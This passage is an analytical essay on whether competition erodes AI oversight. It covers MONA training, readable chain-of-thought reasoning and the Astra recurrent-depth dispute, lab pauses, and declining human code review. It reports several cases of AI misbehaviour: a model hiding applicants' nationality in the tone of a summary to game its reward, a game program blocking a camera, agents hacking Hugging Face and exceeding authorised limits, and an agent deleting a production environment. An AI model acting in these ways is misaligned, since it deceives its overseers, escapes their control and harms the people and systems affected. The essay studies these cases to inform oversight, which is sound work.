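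In the second setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then use only the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for a teacher from England than for one from Wales. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. The third setting was a simple grid game in which a program could score twice by blocking a camera, and the program trained with MONA did not do this.

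In the first two settings, MONA's scores were lower because the system no longer cheated, and the developer would not have wanted the cheating anyway. But a company that looks only at the score would think MONA made its system worse, and might drop it.

MONA can also rule out good strategies. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because an overseer would not have seen its value. None of their three settings offered such a strategy, so their results don't measure how much a business would lose by missing one.

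An overseer who got help from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, would approve more strategies but would have to trust the forecasters. Basing approval on actual results would allow still more strategies, but it brings the cheating back. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals about nationality returned.

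Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training today's systems with MONA, because they think the harm these systems can do is still limited and that developers should improve their monitoring first. A developer that doesn't use MONA now is therefore following its inventors' advice and isn't necessarily giving in to competition.

### Turning extra computing into lost months

A developer can often make up for a computing cost by waiting, because the amount of computing needed for a given level of performance falls every year. If a checkable system needs 20 percent more computing than an unchecked one, the developer can run it on the original budget once efficiency has improved by 20 percent. The wait is

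months = 12 · ln(cost multiple) / ln(yearly efficiency growth)

The cost multiple is 1.2 if keeping the AI checkable adds 20 percent to the cost, and the yearly efficiency growth is 3 if the computing needed falls to a third each year.

| Extra cost of the checkable system | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |
| Twice the computing | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
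| Ten times the computing | 25.2 months | 15.4 months |

The firm that keeps its system checkable stays two months behind its rival, as long as both improve at the same rate.

A two-month delay can still matter if rivals are close. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index, and the median time that a model has led the index is about seven weeks. A developer would fall behind by that much if its costs rose by about 16 percent when efficiency grows threefold a year, or by 27 percent when it grows sixfold. A 20 percent increase could therefore lose a developer the lead, while a doubling would put it behind by several times the length of a typical lead.

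The shortened reasoning that Anwar and colleagues studied shows how much a better method could reduce the delay. Suppose that shortening halves the amount a model writes. Restoring the full reasoning would double the computing spent on it, equivalent to a delay of 4.6 to 7.6 months. With a method that kept 80 percent of the savings, the model would write about 20 percent more than the shortest version, equivalent to a delay of 1.2 to 2.0 months. But the developer would recover only part of the lost readability.

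A developer that loses first place on an index may still keep its customers, who may have long contracts or care more about price. The index also ranks models rather than companies, so a company's model can lose first place to that company's next one. A developer with money and spare chips can use 20 percent more computing and still release its system on time. The conversion into months applies best when a developer is already using all the computing it can get.

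### Why a person's reading time is different

Suppose the head of logistics needs two hours to review each plan, however much computing the retailer buys, and the AI needs t hours to do its part. The job then takes t + 2 hours instead of t, so the review slows it down by a factor of 1 + 2/t.

| Time the AI needs | Time with a two-hour review | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 7 hours | 1.4 times |
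| 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 times |
| 6 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes | 21 times |

A check that adds 20 percent to an AI's computing still adds 20 percent when the AI gets faster, but a human review then slows the work by a larger proportion. If an AI works for five hours and a person spends two hours reading the result, cutting the AI's time to six minutes makes the AI 50 times as fast but the whole job only 3.3 times as fast. Even an AI that worked instantly would make the job only 3.5 times as fast, because the two hours of reading would remain.

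Review time matters most when each plan depends on the result of the previous one. In 42 hours, a retailer that reviews every six-minute job could complete 20 jobs one after another, while a rival without reviews could complete 420. The rival could try something, see how customers respond and adjust many times while the first retailer was still reviewing.

If the jobs don't depend on one another, the AI can start the next one while someone reads the plan from the previous one. Checking then mostly adds wages instead of delay. If the AI produces a plan every six minutes and a person needs two hours to read one, keeping the AI busy would take 20 people reading at the same time.

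The retailer could also have its head of logistics approve larger plans less often. If one plan covers 50 six-minute jobs, the AI works for five hours, and a two-hour review makes the whole process take 1.4 times as long. This works if she can still understand the larger plan in two hours and the AI doesn't need to change it along the way. If she reviewed each job separately, she would have less than two and a half minutes per job to keep the same slowdown. Even the contractors checking grade-school maths, who had 45 seconds, made mistakes.

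Better information can make the time she spends more useful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people decided whether to approve requests from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt, but 29 of 120 with the fullest display, which was designed to make the consequences clear. They also approved fewer legitimate requests with the fullest display, 103 of 120 instead of 110.

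With the better display, people refused 37 more unsafe requests but also 7 more legitimate ones, and a firm would have to count those 7 as part of the cost of keeping its AI checkable. Most of the improvement in blocking unsafe requests came from giving people more facts. Presenting the same facts by their consequences instead of in time order made a smaller difference, which could have been chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

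### Will the cost stay small?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in early 2023 that people are too quick to assume that competition will make developers drop any safety measure with a drawback. He pointed out that capability has many parts and restricting some of them can make a product more valuable. His example was training language models to follow instructions, which narrows what they write but, as Leike also reported, makes customers prefer them.

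Millidge also thought that there is no demand for many of the most dangerous capabilities. A machine that plans billions of years ahead is worth no more to a company today than one that plans over a much shorter period, so preventing such long plans would cost the company almost nothing. This argument works best for extremely long plans. A retailer might pay more for a system that can plan a year ahead instead of a month, and more again for five years. A series of these useful improvements could leave it with a dangerous planner it never wanted.

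His economic argument was that only a very efficient market would punish every small cost. He expected a few fairly cautious technology companies to dominate AI and to have enough slack to accept some costs. He noted that OpenAI had apparently held back GPT-4 for months before a partial release. Epoch's figure of seven weeks suggests that the leading developers now have less slack. But developers are only part of the market, and a 20 percent rise in computing bills may matter little to a retailer with loyal customers.

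Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replies that an AI with a human in the loop is always slower than one without. A developer can make reasoning more efficient or explanations clearer, but the system still has to wait if a person must read something before it acts. How much this matters depends on the job, because a review that makes one job take 21 times as long may make another take only 1.4 times as long.

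Byrnes is right that reviewing a plan delays the start of work, but a review can also reduce the total time needed to finish the job properly if it prevents mistakes that take a long time to fix. Suppose that one plan in ten has a serious fault that would take 30 hours to repair. Skipping the reviews saves two hours per plan but adds an average of three hours of repairs, so a retailer that could catch every fault would finish sooner by checking. If its reviewers caught only half of the faults, the reviews would save an average of an hour and a half of repairs per plan, which is less than the two hours they take.

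Yudkowsky goes much further, arguing that no plan humans can check is powerful enough for the task he cares most about, which is preventing anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. A plan that powerful would depend on the AI understanding things that people don't, so people couldn't work out all its consequences and confirm that it was safe. If he is right, an AI limited to checkable plans could not do this task, however much extra computing it had.

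Christiano answers that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 work. Farquhar and colleagues similarly assume that an overseer will often be able to judge whether a step in a plan is useful without being able to complete the whole plan.

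A supply-chain plan is harder to check than a multiplication because it relies on predictions. AlphaGo's 37th move also counts somewhat against Christiano's view, since top players saw the move and still misjudged it. But a retailer only needs a plan good enough to keep up with other retailers, not one powerful enough to save humanity. Yudkowsky could therefore be right about his task, and the retailer could still compete using plans that people can check.

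Christiano's answer also doesn't solve the problem of time. Suppose the head of logistics would need 200 hours to devise a plan and only two hours to check it. Checking a plan is a hundred times easier for her than devising one. But if the AI devises the plan in six minutes, her check takes 20 times as long as the AI's work.

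## Have AI developers given up readable reasoning to keep pace?

A retailer can read its AI system's reasoning only if the developer keeps it readable. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly does more of its work between written words. Researchers immediately argued about whether the company had given up the readable reasoning it had promised to protect.

### A warning from rival laboratories

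About 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had warned in July 2025 that this might happen. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), described written reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity for AI safety. They wrote as individuals, not for their employers. The group included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Pachocki and Greenblatt disagreed in public about Astra a year later.

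Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model might write down what an overseer needs to know. The model may be unable to finish a hard task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write it out because it learned to do so from human text. The first reason gives the overseer more protection, because further training can change a tendency.

They also named four pressures that could make reasoning less readable. Training models much more heavily to get the right answer could make the notes drift away from ordinary language. If developers train the notes, for example to be shorter or less offensive, the notes may stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. Training the final answers to look good could have a similar effect, because the same model writes both. New designs could let a model reason at length without writing anything.

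Competition need not be behind all of these cases, since a developer can also damage readable reasoning by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training, and Redwood Research staff examined the episode in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask for a ban on new designs, so a developer might still use one that lacked readable reasoning and explain the decision in the document it publishes with the model. They thought a small loss of monitorability might even be justified if it came with a dramatic improvement in alignment.

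The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, takes a slightly stricter position in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps until other ways of inspecting a model offer similar insight. That condition rarely holds when one design is cheaper to run. The Forum also warned that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

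### Running the same layers again

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Pachocki did not deny the report. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

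Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer does some calculation and passes the result up to the next. After the top layer, the model adds a word or part of a word to the text and starts again from the bottom. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes it down, so a long chain of reasoning has to leave a written trail.

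Recurrent depth adds another way back. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with four layers that sends the output of layer 3 back to layer 2, so that the pair runs three times before layer 4 takes over:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The developer has to store only four layers, but the model runs them in a loop, doing eight layers' worth of calculation before it writes anything. The loop passes along a long list of numbers, which people cannot read as they would read text.

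Looped models are commercially attractive because they get more performance out of a model of a given size. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

Each extra pass still takes about as much computing as a pass through an ordinary layer. Suppose a customer's budget covers 240,000 layer passes. A model that makes 120 passes per word can write 2,000 words of reasoning, while one that makes 240 can write only 1,000. Both do the same amount of calculation, but the second leaves an overseer half as much to read. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this trade-off explains why OpenAI would run its layers a few times rather than a thousand.

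How much looping helps depends on the task. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes an experiment by German researchers, who compared a 12-layer model that could run each layer up to three times with a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computing. The looped model scored 6.4 percent better on maths, but looping barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store rather than work out. These models were tiny by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much performance OpenAI gained from looping.

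### Counting the steps that nobody can read

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure for comparing designs by how much a model can do before it has to write. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can do between two readable results. Calculations that can happen at the same time do not add to it. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, then two, then the last one, so the depth is three.

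For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the length of the text, counted in words and parts of words. At the greatest length the model can handle, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, because an ordinary transformer has to write something down after every pass through its layers.

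Passing hidden results from each word to the next increases a model's depth far more than repeating some layers two or three times before each word, which Astra reportedly does. With 100 layers and a text of 100,000 words, a path through the model could take 100 steps up through the layers and 100,000 steps across the words before reaching anything readable, about a thousand times as many as going up through the layers alone.

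The count also depends on what a reader accepts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma, for instance, drafts a passage and revises it over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate text is readable, and 28.6 times if it is not.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest a rule for such cases. An intermediate result counts as readable if it is text, or something similar such as computer code, whose meaning the model learned from its initial training on human material. The developer must not have added new symbols, or altered the model so that it treats the text as a code for something else. Because the rule depends only on how a developer plans to build, train and run a model, the developer can apply it before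 spending money on training.

A model can pass this test even if its reasoning is hard to follow. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore the effects of ordinary later training, so they count text as readable even if that training has garbled it. A developer could therefore keep the depth constant while the reasoning becomes less readable.

### The argument over Astra

Greenblatt wrote that, if The Information was right, the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several of the alarmed experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

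Neither the 2025 paper nor the Forum's brief sets a red line in Adler's sense, since both let developers weigh readability against other things. Many researchers had hoped for a stronger norm, in which no company ever gives up monitorability for performance. That would be easier to enforce than a limit on the amount of recurrence, because if two loops are acceptable, a company that is behind can argue that three are hardly worse, and its rivals can then argue for four.

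Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which the company released in 2023. Astral Codex Ten explains that this might be reassuring because an overseer should care how many steps a model can take before it writes, whether it takes them through new layers or by reusing old ones. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody protested that this made the models harder to oversee. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a bigger ordinary model would have the same effect.

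This is a good answer to the claim that Astra has stopped reasoning in words, but a weaker one to the worry about precedent. When OpenAI doubled the number of layers between GPT-2 and GPT-3, nobody was relying on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so the lack of protest then is little evidence that doubling the depth is safe now. OpenAI also never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 had, so outsiders cannot convert "within a factor of two" into a number.

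Greenblatt welcomed the information but found it incomplete. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports his point that Astra could have a "dial" that OpenAI has set to a low depth and could easily turn up. Unlike an ordinary model, whose number of layers is fixed once training ends, a looped model can run its layers more times later if its training has prepared it for that. Pachocki's figure may therefore describe a setting that OpenAI could change under pressure without building a new model.

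In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't establish whether the loops are responsible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and Astra differs from Sol in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the loops, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without them.

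OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI regards alignment as its main way of preventing misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

Better alignment could make up for weaker monitoring, although it would not make a plan any easier to check. Suppose the older model misbehaves in 10 out of 10,000 tasks and its monitors miss a fifth of those cases, leaving two unnoticed. If the newer model misbehaves in only five tasks, its monitors can miss two-fifths of the cases and still leave only two unnoticed. But a fall in flagged cases is weaker evidence of better alignment when monitoring has also become harder, because some of the fall could come from cases the monitors missed.

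### What OpenAI's chief scientist wrote about the race

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages in training. This makes it harder to separate the reasoning that the company tries to leave alone from the output that it corrects. Models have also become much more capable without writing any reasoning. Pachocki attributes this to better initial training. He does not mention recurrent depth, which could plausibly contribute because it allows more calculation between words.

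He does not think the decline is inevitable, and OpenAI is working on ways to reverse it, including monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity. But he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If he is right, a developer that lets its models become hard to monitor may later have to slow down, so readable reasoning would be useful even to a company that only wants to be first.

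Pachocki says OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had originally planned because its leaders believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of advanced AI. The company now focuses on AI that can improve itself because he believes this is the only way to remain there. Yet he does not think greatly accelerating this research, especially in the short term, is the right choice for the research community as a whole.

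A retailer in the prisoner's dilemma would reason the same way. But Pachocki also says OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling where necessary. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he calls for governments to coordinate internationally. Companies in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not slow down voluntarily, so his hope makes more sense if they are in something like an assurance game, or if they are worried enough about the danger to accept the commercial loss.

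Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence, because the world will need capable, aligned AI to protect it from dangerous AI. This gives a company a reason other than profit to keep up with its rivals, and every leading developer could cite it at the same time. He warns against letting it become an excuse for recklessness.

The essay also describes a decision that served both commercial interest and readable reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the written reasoning from users. Pachocki says the company did so mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and secondarily to stop others from using it to train copies of the model. OpenAI's own monitors could still read it all. Kahn notes that moving reasoning out of the text would also make copying harder, but OpenAI can already get much of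 that benefit by hiding the text from customers.

### Have rivals followed?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting organisation called the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. In an assurance game, one company's small step can matter because it can make rivals less confident that everyone will preserve readable reasoning. A rival that was 80 percent sure of this may now be only 60 percent sure, and it may change its own plans even if Astra is perfectly safe.

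Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI developers have given up readable reasoning to keep pace, because the leading companies rarely publish how they build their best models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how well outsiders could monitor a model's reasoning, and reports an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which no company disclosed all four. Companies trying to find out whether their competitors still protect readable reasoning would have to rely largely on what those competitors choose to say.

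In March 2026, before the dispute began, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs to preserve readable reasoning. They also released a tool that calculates an upper limit on any model's opaque serial depth, which makes it easier for a company to show that it has kept the depth low. But their research paper does not bind Google.

Outsiders can see more of how open-weight models work, because anyone can download and inspect them. Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones. At least one Chinese model, Nanbeige 4.2, repeats its layers, so OpenAI is not alone in using the technique. Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found in November 2026 that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. They expect slow growth to continue if developers keep scaling up ordinary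 transformers, but warn of a much larger jump if developers adopt designs that reason mainly in hidden results. Such designs may not work well enough yet, so the slow growth so far doesn't prove that developers are holding back. Astral Codex Ten notes that developers cannot currently train models to keep looping until the models solve a problem, however long that takes, because models learn to reason largely from human text.

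According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was developing AI systems that could improve themselves, and admitted that people might lose control of them. It argued that it could not simply pause, because the "least cautious actors" would catch up and everyone might be less safe. This argument is about the pace of research, not readable reasoning, but a company could use it to justify dropping almost any safeguard that its rivals do not share.

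### Pauses in the middle of the race

In the same summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work to their own disadvantage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

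OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. OpenAI said that the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research. It had also expanded its monitoring, which now used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models it monitored.

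OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but more pauses followed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company announced in September that it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

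These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies always give in to competitive pressure. Both companies had strong rivals, and no law appears to have forced them to stop. No team in the role-playing game Intelligence Rising held back its most advanced AI in this way.

The pauses may have set developers back fairly little, though. A model typically leads Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, more than three times as long as a two-week pause. If the computing needed for a given performance falls three- to sixfold a year, a two-week delay is equivalent to needing only 4 to 7 percent more computing. Doing without recurrent depth could set a developer back much further. If an ordinary model needed twice as much computing as a looped one, the low end of the savings Kahn cites, the developer would be 4.6 to 7.6 months behind. OpenAI probably saved less than that because it limited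 the loops, but without them it would lose the saving on every answer, whereas a pause is temporary.

The harm that led to the pauses was also easier to see. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI knew that its models could break into other companies' systems, and everyone knew whose models had done it. In the keep-or-drop condition, both the chance of harm and the firm's share of the cost had gone up. When reasoning gradually becomes less readable, there is no victim who can sue, and if this contributes to an accident years later, it may be impossible to prove the connection. Companies that pause after a serious accident may still not protect a safeguard whose loss hasn't hurt anyone yet.

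### Does competition explain the choice?

A columnist in Mint thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, decided that the commercial edge was worth pursuing as the company approached a sale of shares that could value it at $1 trillion. She compares AI companies to countries that arm themselves for safety, frighten their neighbours into doing the same and leave everyone in more danger. However, she infers Altman's motive from the company's situation and offers no record of how OpenAI made the decision.

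Cost alone could explain the choice just as well. Even a developer without rivals would want a model that does the same work with less computing, because it could keep the savings as profit. Competition adds to this incentive because customers can leave for a cheaper rival. Showing that competition was decisive would require evidence that OpenAI would have kept the older design if its competitors had promised to keep theirs.

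The limit on Astra's loops is just as ambiguous. OpenAI may have given up some performance to keep the reasoning readable, as its researchers say. But if Astral Codex Ten is right that many more loops would have been a poor use of computing anyway, the company may have given up very little. Outsiders can't tell which is true unless OpenAI publishes how Astra performs with more loops.

OpenAI's spending on monitoring is better evidence that it still values oversight, because a company that wanted only to be fast and cheap would not run monitors at a cost of 20 percent. But the value of this spending depends on how much the monitors can detect from what the models write. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened at Hugging Face.

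OpenAI had probably settled on Astra's design before that attack, since it was already testing the model's abilities by early August. The design is therefore weak evidence of how the company weighs readable reasoning now that it has needed such reasoning in an emergency. Its next models will be better evidence, especially if a competitor releases a cheaper model with deeper loops and OpenAI has to decide whether to match it.

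## Do companies that use AI still check its work?

A developer can keep its model's reasoning readable, but the companies that use the model still have to read it. The best records of whether they do come from software development, because AI now writes much of the code and programmers' tools log who approved each change. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change, called a pull request. Traditionally, a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code, and can comment, ask for corrections or reject it. This checks an action rather than a whole plan, but a person judges the action before it takes effect.

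### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of changes each engineer finished per month, and it paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the unnamed company's internal records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

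The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.46 times its old level by April 2026.

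The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Averaged over all the months after a developer started, the estimates range from about 14 to 42 percent depending on the method, and the results from the two strictest methods were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. But the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

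The company's reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported these figures. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 39 percent of changes before the target and 21 percent at the end, and approved most of the others they reviewed without comment.

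Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 changes the company used to make:

| What people did with the change | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

*Calculated from rounded figures in the study by He and colleagues.*

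The company's staff therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on more of them. But the number of changes that nobody checked rose about ninefold, because the AI's output grew faster than the staff's capacity to read it.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of proposed changes that the company accepted fell gradually from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and reveal little about whether the code will be hard to maintain. For example, nobody would undo a change because of a security hole they hadn't noticed.

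They also think the company was close to a best case for AI, with unlimited tools, enthusiastic managers and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software might gain less from AI and have less extra code to review.

### Do reviewers go easier on AI?

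The evidence from this company doesn't suggest that human review fell because people trust AI code more than their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and found that those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled changes also drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to acceptance. Review became rarer for both kinds of change because the same people had to read them all.

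*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so it probably reflects who uses AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI code.

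Reviewers in those organisations also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, on every kind of change. The paper takes this as a sign that people are paying less attention. But longer code could explain part of the drop. If the AI uses twice as many lines to make a change, a reviewer who leaves the same number of comments leaves half as many per line.

The evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and often contribute to, is more mixed. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five AI agents it examined drew more comments on average than human changes, even though projects accepted the agents' changes faster. The first figure mostly concerns people who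 used AI as an assistant, and a maintainer may accept a colleague's work with little scrutiny but look harder at a change that an agent submitted by itself. Many open-source projects also never had a second person to review changes, so a missing review there need not mean that somebody dropped a check.

### How a check decays while the rule stays in force

A company can require a person to approve everything and still lose most of the benefit of that rule. At the company He and colleagues studied, a reviewer working the same hours as before would have had half as much time for each change. The typical change was also about 1.7 times as long, leaving less than a third as much time for each line. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

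*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. An agent keeps asking for permission, its user keeps granting it, and eventually the user stops paying close attention to what they approve. The user usually also has a job to finish, and every refusal delays it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view.

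They also describe shortcuts that experienced programmers take when they supervise coding agents. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These habits are reasonable ways to save time, but they are a serious problem for a rule that relies on people checking plans, because a person who approves a plan and never looks at the agent's actions has checked only what the agent said it would do.

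Skill fades more slowly than attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Suppose the retailer's head of logistics spent twenty years planning deliveries before the AI took over. She can see that a plan depends too heavily on one port because she has lived through a port strike. Her successor, who has only approved the system's plans, may not know to check for that. The retailer's approval records would look the same after the successor took over.

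Mitchell and her co-authors add that the decline can reinforce itself. Training a model on users' approvals rewards persuasive explanations and, if those users are tired, confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The overseer then has even less information for checking the work.

This position paper gathers research from many fields but does not measure how fast any of this happens in companies. Some of its evidence is also thin, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. It answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a list of search results is much easier than following an agent through a long task while it acts. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt at all.

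Many of their remedies take little effort compared with reading everything. Besides planting known errors to test its reviewers, a company can watch for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. It can have people write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, and do some of the work unaided to keep their skills. It can also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they review. At the company with the doubling target, the official measure counted finished changes, so an hour spent on a careful review could only hold the count down.

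### What happened at Amazon

Amazon has both added human approval and argued against relying on it. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud tool that shows customers their spending failed in one region. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by GeekWire, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed a person for setting the access permissions wrongly and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to approve access to the systems customers use.

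This is a clear case of a company adding a human check after a failure. The check controls who can access live systems, but it doesn't require anyone to understand an AI's plan.

A better-known story from March 2026 is much less certain. After several outages of Amazon's shopping site, including one that lasted six hours, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on changes they made with AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both this report and Amazon's denial that any such requirement existed. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an out-of-date internal page, and that none involved AI-written code.

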